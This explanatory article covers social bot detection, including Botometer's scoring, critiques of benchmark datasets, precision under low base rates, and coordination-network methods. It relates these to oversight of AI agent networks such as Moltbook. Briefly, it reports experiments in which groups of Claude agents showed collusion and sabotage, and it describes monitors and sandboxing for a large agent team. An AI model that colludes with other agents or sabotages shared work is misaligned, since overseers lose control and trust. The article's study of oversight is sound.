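# What social bot detection teaches about overseeing networks of AI agents

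## What is a social bot, and what is a network of AI agents?

A social bot is a social media account that software runs, wholly or in part. Social bots post, like, follow and reply as people do, and some exist to inflate a celebrity's following or push a political message. For about fifteen years, researchers and platforms have built tools to find these accounts on networks whose members were mostly human. Since early 2026 there have also been public networks whose members are mostly AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) chooses and carries out actions, such as posting, buying or using other software. Overseers of agent networks face problems that bot researchers know well, including spam, fake crowds and operators who hide. But bot researchers could treat automation as a warning sign, which doesn't work in an agent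 network because nearly every member is automated. How much of their work applies to agent networks therefore depends first on what they were trying to detect.

### Bots, sockpuppets, trolls and Sybil accounts

Scholars, journalists and policymakers have used the word "bot" for many things, including chatbots (programs that hold a conversation) and computers that criminals control remotely through malware. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a bot as a social media account that is totally or partially automated. The paper uses automation as its only criterion because it is a matter of fact, unlike an account's intent or its skill at passing for a person, which are matters of judgement. The definition is broad enough to include the account of a shopkeeper who writes all the posts personally and uses a program only to publish them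 on schedule.

Other terms describe a pretence or a kind of conduct, and none of them implies that software is involved. A sockpuppet is a false identity that someone uses to pass for another person, often to support their own side of an argument. Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one operator runs while presenting them as independent. A troll is someone who posts to provoke or disrupt, sometimes for pay. Coordinated inauthentic behavior, a policy category that Facebook made prominent, covers accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing.

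Automation, deception and harm can each occur without the other two. A news aggregator account that is clearly labelled as one is automated, but it deceives nobody and is useful to its followers. A novelist who opens a second account under an invented name and writes a few posts by hand praising their own book deceives readers, but does little damage. Someone who sends abuse to a stranger by hand, under their real name, does harm without automation or deception. Large manipulation campaigns often combine all three, which may be why people confuse the terms.

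### Agents, operators and model providers

An AI agent with a social media account fits Cresci and colleagues' definition of a bot, but its actions are produced differently from those of most older bots. A bot that reposts everything a candidate writes follows a rule its programmer wrote. An agent's language model generates each next step from the current situation, including what other accounts have just posted, so two agents with identical software may act quite differently.

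The operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent and gives it instructions. The model provider is the company that runs the language model the agent depends on. One example of an agent program is OpenClaw, which is free and was first published by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can manage files and connect to messaging apps such as Signal, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The person who installs it is the operator. The language model usually runs on the servers of a model provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. An operator with enough hardware can instead run a freely downloadable model at home, so no outside company sees what the agent is doing.

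### Where agents already meet other agents

The best-known agent network is Moltbook, a forum that Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called "submolts", vote one another's posts up or down, and comment on posts or on other comments. The site can rank posts by their vote scores. People may read the forum, but its rules allow only agents to post. To take part, a person sets up an agent, usually with OpenClaw, tells it to join, and claims it through a post on X. The agent then reads and writes through an interface meant for programs, and Schlicht says it checks the forum about every half hour.

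*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) draws on 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments by 184,909 active agents on Moltbook, collected between 27 January and 6 October 2026. About half of the stored comments came from spam floods on a small set of threads. The number of agents active in a given week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. At the end of the period, Moltbook still received roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few tens of new agents became active each day. Registrations are a poor guide to the site's size. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents within weeks of opening and almost 2.9 million by June, of which it listed about 207,000 as human-verified.

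Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr. A spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* singled out the founders' "always-on directory" as a way of connecting agents. The Decoder reported at the time that existing customers could keep using the site temporarily. The site was still running in the autumn.

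Smaller forums like Moltbook also exist. One is 1F916, a public forum for agents that has no logins or accounts, whose front page Rheingold (2026) quoted in August. A participant is whoever holds a particular key, and nothing prevents a person from posting by hand.

Agents also interact while doing tasks for their users. Personal agents such as OpenClaw and Meta's Muse act on a user's behalf, and a business they deal with may have its own agent. In April 2025, Google introduced a common protocol called Agent2Agent. It lets agents from different makers find one another and exchange messages, using published "Agent Cards" that describe what each agent can do.

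Agents have traded with each other in at least one real trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each volunteer, and each had a budget of $100. Anthropic promised that the volunteers would actually exchange the goods their agents agreed on.

The largest groups with a shared task are work teams. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) described a feature, new in February, that lets a lead agent in Anthropic's programming tool hand out work to several teammates running in parallel. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported on a team of one lead and 999 helpers that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work in a shared database, and nobody told them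 how to organise themselves beyond the split into lead and helpers.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents cooperate well when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, as in a team with a boss. They struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with separate goals, as on a forum or in a market. The paper describes true multiagent systems as still at an early stage, but says it is plausible that agents will soon interact with each other more than people interact with people or with agents.

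### Is it automated, who controls it, and what is it trying to do?

An overseer who comes across an unfamiliar account can ask whether it is automated, who controls it, and what it is used for. Answering one of these questions reveals little about the others. For example, Cresci and colleagues point out that a team of social media managers usually runs a US Congress member's account through dedicated software. A detector that labels the account a bot may be right about the software, but the label doesn't show who runs the account or whether they are doing anything wrong.

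Most bot detection dealt only with automation. Researchers usually train a program to classify accounts as human-operated or automated, based on their profiles, behaviour, contacts and language. This was a sensible place to start on a mostly human network. Software makes accounts easy to create and replace, so people who wanted a fake crowd tended to use it, and automation could serve as a proxy for what worried platforms. Later methods that compared whole groups of accounts came closer to addressing who controlled them.

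On an agent network, the label no longer works as a stand-in, because a fraudster's agent and a pensioner's shopping assistant both get it. Its meaning is also less clear, because human involvement varies. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, Scott Alexander describes the range: one operator lets the agent post whatever it likes, another sets a topic, and a third supplies the exact text. He argues that people cannot have dictated everything, since the comments arrive too fast. People probably did shape some posts, and DW quoted one observer who linked a few to people marketing particular products. In February, Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz said there was no way to verify whether a given post came from an agent or a person posing as one (Fortune, 2026). Moltbook then added a puzzle meant to keep humans out, although a human can have an AI solve it. Personal agents can also have people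 behind them. Human contractors placed some of the phone calls that users made through Muse, according to internal Meta posts seen by Reuters and described in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Who controls the agents matters more in this setting, and is often just as hard to determine. Wiz traced the first 1.5 million registered agents on Moltbook to about 17,000 people. Running many agents openly is not deceptive, but a reader who sees fifty of them agree cannot tell whether they have one operator or fifty.

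Purpose is the hardest of the three to establish, since an agent's aims can change after its operator sets them. De Marzo and colleagues write that a Moltbook agent's posts depend on its operator's instructions, the context it has built up from earlier exchanges, and whatever it encounters while browsing. Another agent's post can therefore change what it does next. Harm may not require a malicious operator. Anthropic's researchers found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents, and they warn that quirks harmless in one agent might compound across many.

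The overseers of the thousand-agent proof team knew from the start that every member was automated and who had set the team up. They still needed safeguards, all of which focused on what the agents were doing. Each agent worked in a sealed-off environment without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

### How to read a detector's results

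Whichever question a detector addresses, researchers judge it with the same few measures. Suppose a network has 10,000 accounts, 500 of them bots, and that the researchers already know which ones. They call such correct labels the ground truth. The base rate, meaning the share of the population that belongs to the class they are looking for, is 5 percent. An invented detector gives these results:

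| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Human accounts | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| All accounts | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of bots that the detector finds, here 450 of 500, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of human accounts that it wrongly flags, here 475 of 9,500, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, here 450 of 925, or about 49 percent. People easily confuse precision with the false positive rate. More than half of the flagged accounts here are human, even though the false positive rate is only 5 percent, because humans far outnumber bots. If the researchers had tested the same detector on 500 bots and 500 humans, it would have wrongly flagged only 25 humans, and its precision would have been about 95 percent.

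F1 combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1. It is their harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum), which stays close to the lower of the two. This detector's F1 is 0.63. Accuracy, the share of all accounts labeled correctly, is a worse guide when bots are rare. This detector's accuracy is just under 95 percent, and a program that never flagged any account would score exactly 95 percent.

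Many detectors give each account a score, and their users decide how high a score must be before they act. A lower cut-off catches more bots but also wrongly flags more people. AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups across all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human account, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC compares one bot with one human at a time, it does not depend on the base rate. Even if a detector has an excellent AUROC, most of the accounts it flags can still be human when bots are scarce.

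If the invented detector were used on an agent network with 9,500 automated accounts and 500 human ones, and its recall and false positive rate stayed the same, its precision would rise to 99.7 percent and its F1 to 0.95. These high scores would not help an overseer, because a rule that flags every account would get an F1 of 0.97. An overseer might instead want to find the 100 agents, among 10,000, that work for a single fraudster. A detector for those agents with the same 90 percent recall and 5 percent false positive rate would flag 90 of them, along with 495 agents that belong to other people.

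## How were single bot accounts detected, and how accurate was it?

The first work on detecting automated social media accounts appeared in January 2010. Most early methods examined one account at a time and relied on supervised machine learning, in which a program learns to classify new cases from examples that people have labelled. Cresci explains in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) that this approach assumes bots and people differ clearly enough to be told apart by the features of a single account.

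The best-known detector of this kind was Botometer, a free tool for Twitter from Indiana University. It launched in 2014 as Bot or Not, and *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) describes it as the first public bot detector for Twitter. By 2022 it was handling about a quarter of a million queries a day, according to *Botometer 101* (2022). Researchers used it to count bots in debates about elections, vaccines and the stock market, or to remove bots from their data before studying people. Any errors it made therefore carried over into many published studies.

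### How Botometer scored an account

Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, first needed accounts they could treat as known bots and known humans. They started with about 15,000 bots that other researchers had caught with honeypots, which are decoy accounts that attract spammers, and added about 16,000 human accounts.

For each account, a program downloaded up to 200 of its latest tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned it. The program reduced this data to 1,150 numbers, called features. Some described the profile, such as the age of the account, the length of its screen name and whether it still had the default picture. Others described the timing of its tweets, their wording (for example, the proportion of verbs), their emotional tone, the accounts it exchanged retweets and mentions with, and the shape of the network those exchanges formed. When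 a feature had many values, like the gaps between tweets, the program recorded eight summary statistics, including the mean, minimum, maximum and a measure of irregularity.

Varol and colleagues then trained a random forest to predict the label from combinations of features. A random forest consists of many decision trees, in this case 100. Each tree is a series of yes/no questions about the features (does the account have more than 1,000 followers?) that ends in a label of "bot" or "human". A single tree tends to pick up quirks of its training examples, so each tree is trained on a different random part of the data and the results are combined. A new account's score was the share of trees that labelled it a bot, so 70 out of 100 gave a score of 0.7.

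A score of 0.7 means only that an account looks more like the training bots than an account scoring 0.3 does. Many users misread it as a 70 percent chance that the account was a bot, so the team later displayed scores on a scale from 0 to 5 (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023, *Social Bots*).

Anyone who wanted a yes-or-no answer also had to choose a threshold. Varol and colleagues tried many on their labelled accounts and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. Pew Research Center chose 0.43 after comparing scores with small hand-coded samples, Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger used 0.76 in a study of German political parties' followers, and many others simply used 0.5.

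The team split the labelled accounts into five parts, trained the forest on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The AUROC was 0.95. However, the test accounts came from the same collections as the training accounts, and the bots among them were several years old. Varol and colleagues therefore built a harder test from about 14 million recently active English-language accounts. They drew 300 accounts from each tenth of the score range and, with four volunteers, labelled all 3,000 by hand. On these accounts the original forest's AUROC fell to 0.85. The old bots had mostly scored around 0.9, but the newer ones clustered around 0.6, much closer to human scores. Adding the new accounts to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.94.

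The labels were uncertain. The annotators had seen examples of bots and humans but had no precise rules to follow, and pairs of them agreed on only 75 percent of the accounts they had both examined. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* describes an experiment in which hundreds of experienced social media users recognised 91 percent of older bots but only 24 percent of newer ones. When annotators miss a bot, they label it as human. A detector trained on those labels learns to make the same mistake, which is then counted as a correct answer when the detector is tested against such labels.

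Later versions added new training data, and *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) introduced a new design for version 4. The team had noticed that people behave fairly similarly, while different types of bot are recognisable by different features. Fake followers, for example, follow far more accounts than follow them, while old-fashioned spambots stand out by their use of adjectives in product promotions. Version 4 had a separate forest for each type of bot and another for humans, and used whichever forest's result was clearest. Its AUROC on labelled data was 0.99.

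### The estimate that 9 to 15 percent of accounts were bots

Varol and colleagues also ran their detector on the 14 million active accounts. The estimated share of bots was 9 percent when they trained the detector only on the honeypot bots, and up to 15 percent when they trained it only on the hand-labelled accounts. Mixtures of the two gave figures in between. The range therefore reflects the choice of training examples rather than a survey's margin of error. The researchers thought that even 15 percent might be too low, because sophisticated bots could have fooled the annotators. Twitter's estimate in 2014 was between 5 and 8.5 percent.

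In 2015 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, organised a challenge to detect Twitter bots in anti-vaccine campaigns. The task was narrower than Botometer's because it concerned malicious automated activity within a single debate. Cresci and colleagues count the challenge among the field's lasting achievements and write that its findings became part of defence and cybersecurity strategies.

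### Activity sequences and graph neural networks

Some researchers tried to detect bots without labelled examples. In one method, known as digital DNA or social fingerprinting, a program writes each account's activity as a string of letters. If A stands for a tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet, an account that tweets, retweets twice and replies becomes ATTC. The program then looks for unusually long sequences shared by many accounts in a large group. These suggest that the accounts follow the same script, because people rarely do the same things in the same order for long. *A Network Topology Approach to Bot Classification* (2018) gives the method's accuracy as 92.9 percent. The method can only find bots that resemble other accounts in the group, so it would miss a lone bot with its own routine.

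Graph neural networks use an account's connections to help detect bots. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights until its outputs match the labels in its training data. The graph version starts with a list of numbers for each account and repeatedly mixes in the numbers of connected accounts. After a few rounds, an account's numbers also describe the accounts around it, so a bot with an unremarkable profile may be recognisable by its connections. On TwiBot-20, a dataset of about 8,300 labelled accounts, one of the best of these systems was about 87 percent accurate, compared with 82 percent for a program that only checks whether Twitter has verified the account.

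### What the benchmark datasets measured

The 82 percent figure comes from Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. They examined 11 benchmark datasets, the shared collections of labelled accounts on which researchers train and compare their detectors. At least 58 published papers had used one or more of them. For each dataset they trained a single decision tree that could ask no more than four questions about any account. They gave it only the kinds of information that the best published detector had used, and often less. A selection of the results shows how little the more complex systems gained:

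| Dataset | Questions per account, at most | Accuracy of the simple tree | Best published accuracy (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| midterm-2018 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

For cresci-2017, one of the most widely used datasets, at least two questions each reached 0.98 on their own. One was whether the account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake". The humans in the dataset came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who had mentioned an earthquake and asked about their situation. The word therefore identified people from that project and would be useless for recognising people elsewhere on Twitter.

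Other successful questions had similar explanations. In caverlee-2011, the honeypot collection Botometer began with, an account's creation date separates most bots from most humans. The researchers gathered spam accounts over about eight months from December 2009. Such accounts tend not to last long, so few of those they caught were more than a month old when the collection began. For twibot-2020, the creators started from well-known users, worked outwards through their connections, and automatically labelled every verified account as human.

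If such simple rules scored highly because bots are easy to recognise, a detector trained on one dataset should do well on another. Hays and colleagues tested this with random forests, to rule out the simplicity of the trees as the cause of any failure. They used four features that nearly all the datasets contained: the numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans labelled correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Most forests did no better than guessing on datasets they weren't trained on.

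Training on combined datasets helped little. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all the datasets except one, then tested them on the one left out. Balanced accuracy was 0.55 on twibot-2020, 0.53 on rtbust-2019 and 0.52 on gilani-2017. On new accounts from the datasets they had trained on, these forests scored between 0.76 and 0.78. Forests did well on three other left-out datasets, cresci-2015, cresci-2017 and midterm-2018, but these shared accounts or collection methods with datasets in the training data.

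The detectors might still have failed because each dataset contained a different type of bot, as the designers of Botometer's version 4 had supposed. To test this, Hays and colleagues took only spam bots, from seven datasets, and trained a small decision tree to tell which dataset each came from. It was right 97 percent of the time, with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with less than 0.15 for guessing. A similar tree could even sort human accounts by dataset much better than chance. The only reason for ordinary people to differ so much between datasets is that researchers found them in different ways. This is the strongest evidence that the detectors had largely learned how each dataset was collected.

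The same thing could easily happen with AI agents. Suppose an overseer trains a detector on fraudulent agents from one incident and honest agents from a public directory. The detector may learn to recognise traits of agents in that directory rather than signs of honesty, and its test results would still look excellent.

Cresci and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's developers, object to the study by Hays and colleagues. They argue that a rule that checks verification is unrealistic, because the dataset's creators had used verification to choose and label accounts, and that it is unfair to compare a rule fitted to one dataset with a general-purpose detector. They also point out that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors but criticised the whole field. This last objection is fair, because methods that compare accounts with one another do not learn from labels in the same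 way. The first does little to weaken the study. Hays and colleagues explicitly did not offer their rules as useful detectors, and if a feature such as verification reveals the labels in a dataset, a more complex detector can also exploit it without anyone noticing.

Botometer's developers had found the same weakness. When Yang and colleagues trained forests on one dataset and tested them on another, many of the AUROC values were low. Some were below 0.5, which means that the accounts labelled as bots in one dataset look more like the humans in the other. The two sides disagree mainly about the remedy. Hays and colleagues want dataset creators to explain and justify how they chose and labelled accounts. Cresci and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a representative dataset, because that would require a random sample of all bots, and nobody has a list of the undetected ones. They add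 that bots under one operator naturally share peculiarities, so some bias is unavoidable. If they are right, better documentation would expose the problem but not solve it.

### From error rates to precision

Even if a detector's error rates did carry over to new accounts, its precision would still depend on the base rate. Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of all accounts, a share b × r are bots that the detector flags, and a share (1 − b) × f are humans that it flags by mistake. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

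precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

This is an instance of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause (the account is a bot) after an effect has been observed (the detector flagged it). With 5 percent bots, 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate, precision is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or about 49 percent, as it was for the invented detector in the previous section. When bots are rare, reducing false positives helps much more than catching the last few bots. Lowering the false positive rate to 1 percent would raise precision to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0095), or about 83 percent, while perfect recall would raise it only to 51 percent.

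With recall at 90 percent throughout, precision varies as follows:

| Base rate | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% bots | 15% | 48% |
| 5% bots | 49% | 83% |
| 15% bots | 76% | 94% |

Botometer's measured error rates were higher than these. On the hand-labelled accounts, Varol and colleagues found a false positive rate of 15 percent and a recall of 89 percent. If 15 percent of accounts were bots, about 51 percent of the accounts flagged at those rates would be bots. This precision was probably higher across Twitter as a whole, because the sample drew equally on every part of the score range and so included unusually many doubtful cases.

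Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, measured precision on accounts that were mostly easy to verify as human or bot. They combined members of the US Congress and the German parliament, bots that mostly identified themselves, and accounts hand-labelled by Varol and colleagues, then resampled the data so that 15 percent were bots. At Keller and Klinger's threshold of 0.76, only 59 percent of the accounts that version 3 flagged were bots, and it missed about 80 percent of the bots. By the formula above, these figures imply that it flagged only about 2.5 percent of humans.

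The results also depended on which people the bots were compared with. With the same set of bots, the AUROC was 0.93 when the humans were American politicians and 0.77 when they were German ones. For the German politicians, precision at the same threshold fell to 24 percent. Botometer's developers suggested that some of the German accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whose accounts had scored above the threshold and found one who had linked her Facebook page so that her posts also appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive.

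Scores also changed over time. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser requested a score for every account each day for three months in 2019. Of the self-declared bots, 27 percent scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another. The same was true of 7 percent of the German politicians but fewer than 1 percent of the American ones. A researcher who repeated a study a few weeks later could therefore get a different list of bots, even if no account had changed hands.

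Botometer's developers had tried to account for the base rate in version 3 by adding the Complete Automation Probability, which uses Bayes' rule to turn a score into the probability that the account is a bot. Suppose that half the accounts in the training data were bots, and that an account scoring 0.9 there had a 90 percent chance of being one, or odds of nine to one. If only 15 percent of accounts outside the training data are bots, which is the base rate the developers used, the odds for the same score fall to about 1.6 to one, or a probability of 61 percent. The developers took the typical scores of bots and humans from the training data.

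*Botometer 101* gives an example in which the probability is 90 percent at a raw score of 0.96, so 10 percent of the accounts above that score are human. The tutorial calls this a false positive rate, but it is one minus the precision. Some researchers treated accounts as bots if their probability was above 25 percent, but at that cut-off Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found a precision of only 55 percent and a recall of 29 percent. The adjustment can only be as good as the training data and the assumed base rate, and the base rate of 15 percent came from an earlier version of Botometer.

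### Checking the flagged accounts by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, examined what kinds of accounts studies had counted as bots. Few researchers would share their lists of these accounts, so Gallwitz and Kreil began by repeating one of the studies. Keller and Klinger had reported that the share of bots among the followers of seven German parties rose from 7.1 to 9.9 percent during the 2017 election campaign. In May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil collected about 522,000 followers of the same parties and applied the same threshold of 0.76. Botometer flagged 51.8 percent of them as bots.

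Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th, and examined the resulting 109 by hand. They looked at when the accounts tweeted, what software they used, and what conversations they took part in, and judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, including one belonging to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017. Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with a single tweet received a score close to the maximum.

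For the second check, Adam Dunn and colleagues shared the data behind their study of vaccine-critical information on Twitter. Using a threshold of 0.5, they had counted 197,971 bots among about 5.1 million accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled every 1,500th of these bots, or 132 accounts, 11 of which no longer existed. They judged 116 of the remaining 121 to be human-operated, with no sign of automation. Many belonged to doctors, nurses and public health researchers who used their real names. The other five were at least partly automated but harmless, including a feed of Dutch research jobs and a hospital doctor's account that used a scheduling service. The supposed bots also included two people whose accounts were in the study because they had shared an appeal for a canine blood donor that contained the word "vaccinations".

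Other researchers had reached similar results. In a study of the debate about masks, a team checked 500 users by hand and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29 of them. In another study, only one of 68 flagged accounts was automated.

Gallwitz and Kreil also tested Botometer on well-known people. In April 2018 it flagged 47 percent of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots, and a year later it flagged 0.4 percent. They suspect that the developers had added these accounts to the training data in the meantime. That would also explain why Botometer was so much more accurate on Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's American politicians than on the German ones. Botometer also missed many actual bots, and in 2019 it classified 61 percent of those in a public catalogue as human.

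Gallwitz and Kreil also object on theoretical grounds that studies estimating how common bots are use a circular method. The lower the threshold a researcher chooses, the more bots the study finds. Among the German parties' followers, a threshold of 0.5 would have produced an estimate of 67 percent bots instead of 51.8 percent. Choosing a threshold therefore amounts to making an assumption about the base rate, which is what the researcher wants to measure.

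A researcher who knows a detector's recall and false positive rate in the population under study can, in principle, correct for its errors and estimate the true share of bots. In the invented network, the detector has 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate, and it flags 9.25 percent of accounts. The true share is therefore (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 5 percent. But the researcher has to label a sample from that population by hand first, because the failures across datasets show that error rates measured elsewhere aren't reliable.

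### How Botometer's developers answered

*Botometer 101* accuses unnamed critics of picking small sets of accounts with many errors to discredit the whole field. It welcomes manual checks but asks researchers to share the labelled accounts so that developers can improve their models. Replying to Gallwitz and Kreil, Cresci and colleagues write that the repeat of the German study used a different version of Botometer and different accounts from the original, so it cannot show what Keller and Klinger counted. They also object that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected only 0.04 percent of the flagged accounts, left out suspended ones, and treated accounts that post through linked apps as human, although Botometer's definition includes partial automation.

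The point about versions is sound. The repeat shows that the 2019 tool failed badly on such followers, but not how many of Keller and Klinger's bots were real. The small fraction matters less than the number of accounts in the sample. If the sample was as good as random, finding no bots among 109 accounts makes it unlikely that bots made up more than about 3 percent of the flagged accounts, by Gallwitz and Kreil's criteria. Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight accounts that had posted through Facebook, Instagram or a game. Even if a broader definition counted all eight as bots, more than 90 percent of the sample would still be false alarms.

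Suspended accounts are a more serious gap, because the platform has probably removed the worst bots before anyone could examine them. The gap is small in the vaccine sample, where 116 of the original 132 accounts (88 percent) would still have been human even if all 11 missing accounts had been bots.

Gallwitz and Kreil examined the output of one detector in a few settings, but they call the whole field fundamentally flawed and write that they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. These claims go well beyond this evidence. Cresci and colleagues respond with cases in which platforms used academic detectors to remove large numbers of malicious accounts, or acted on researchers' findings. A detector can help investigators find suspicious accounts and still be unfit for counting bots, because investigators check each account before acting, while researchers studying millions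 of accounts cannot.

By 2022, both sides recommended that researchers check a sample of the results by hand in every new setting, but they still differed on how to use the scores. Yang and colleagues advised users to compare the whole distribution of scores in two groups of accounts instead of choosing a threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already argued against this because groups with the same share of bots could have quite different distributions.

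### What happened to Botometer

Botometer needed fresh data from Twitter for every score. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, and an opinion piece in The Hill reported that May that Botometer was expected to stop working within days. Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) brought the tool back in June 2024 as Botometer X. According to the notice for OSoMe's *botometer* software package, Botometer X returns stored scores based on data from before June 2023. The scores come from BotometerLite, a simpler model the team had built for speed, which uses only profile information. Users can also calculate new scores from data they supply, according to the university's *Botometer Pro Api* catalogue entry.

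The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers some access to data, but Cresci and colleagues describe the resulting programmes as far more limited than what Twitter once offered. Without new data, researchers cannot retrain their detectors to recognise newer bots, including those that use language models.

Many researchers had stopped judging accounts one by one long before then. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* classified 236 detectors published since 2010, and by 2018 new methods that analysed groups of accounts outnumbered those that analysed individual ones.

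## How were groups of coordinated accounts found?

Researchers began to study groups because the accounts in a campaign often look ordinary individually. @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016), the announcement of a talk about LinkedIn's defences, explains that one person may create thousands of fake accounts, any of which may have a believable name and profile. LinkedIn therefore grouped accounts that shared characteristics and judged each group as a whole.

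Campaigns also mix automated accounts with accounts that people run by hand, so even a perfect bot detector would miss part of a campaign. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) reports bot scores for the coordinated accounts found in three case studies. In two of them, most of the accounts had scores typical of humans. A researcher who relied on the tools that produced the scores, Botometer and BotometerLite, would have overlooked most of the accounts in those two studies. These tools can misclassify accounts, so the scores are not firm evidence that people ran them.

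### Building a coordination network

The method of Pacheco and colleagues needs no labelled examples. It assumes that unconnected people behave somewhat independently, so a surprising lack of independence suggests coordination. A researcher first guesses what a campaign would do. For example, an operator promoting a news source might have many accounts retweet the same posts. The researcher would then compare accounts by their retweets. The recorded behaviour used for the comparison is called a behavioural trace. Other traces include images, hashtags, usernames and posting times.

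Suppose four accounts, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, have retweeted six posts between them. A researcher draws a graph with accounts on one side and posts on the other, and a line from each account to every post it retweeted. The researcher then gives rarer posts more weight, because retweeting the same obscure post is stronger evidence of coordination than retweeting the same viral one. For example, *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses the weight ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that retweeted the post.

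| Post | Retweeted by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan | 0.69 |
| 2 | Ana, Ben | 1.10 |
| 3 | Ana, Ben | 1.10 |
| 4 | Ben | 1.61 |
| 5 | Cleo | 1.61 |
| 6 | Dan | 1.61 |

Each account now has a list of six numbers, with the weight of each post it retweeted and zero for each of the others. To compare two accounts, the researcher computes the cosine similarity of their lists, which runs from 0 (no posts in common) to 1 (the same posts in the same proportions). The researcher multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For Ana and Ben, the sum is 0.69² + 1.10² + 1.10², or about 2.89, and the lengths are 1.70 and 2.34. Their similarity is 2.89 / (1.70 × 2.34), or 0.73.

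| Pair | Posts in common | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 3 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Cleo and Dan | 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Ana and Cleo, Ana and Dan | 1 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Ben and Cleo, Ben and Dan | 1 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Cleo and Dan have only the viral post in common, and the weighting reduces their similarity from 0.50 to 0.16. The similarities become the links of the coordination network, a new graph that contains only accounts. The researcher keeps only the strongest links. If just the strongest of the six links is kept here, Ana and Ben form a cluster, while Cleo and Dan drop out. In larger networks, a cluster is usually a set of accounts that the remaining links connect, directly or through other members. Pacheco and colleagues recommend then inspecting each cluster by hand. They also exclude accounts with too little activity to compare.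 Their minimum for retweets was ten, so a real study would have left out all four accounts.

### Five case studies on Twitter

Pacheco and colleagues applied the method to five kinds of trace:

| Subject | What linked two accounts | Links kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username swapping | Having used the same username | All | 7,879 accounts, 722 of them in the largest cluster |
| Hong Kong protests | Posting the same or similar images | Top 1% | 315 accounts in three clusters |
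| US midterm elections, 2018 | Posting an identical sequence of hashtags in one day | All | 1,809 accounts in 617 daily instances |
| The White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer group | Retweeting the same posts | Top 0.5% | Clusters for and against the group |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Posting in the same half-hour periods | Top 0.5% | Clusters promoting coins, and others posting spam or adverts |

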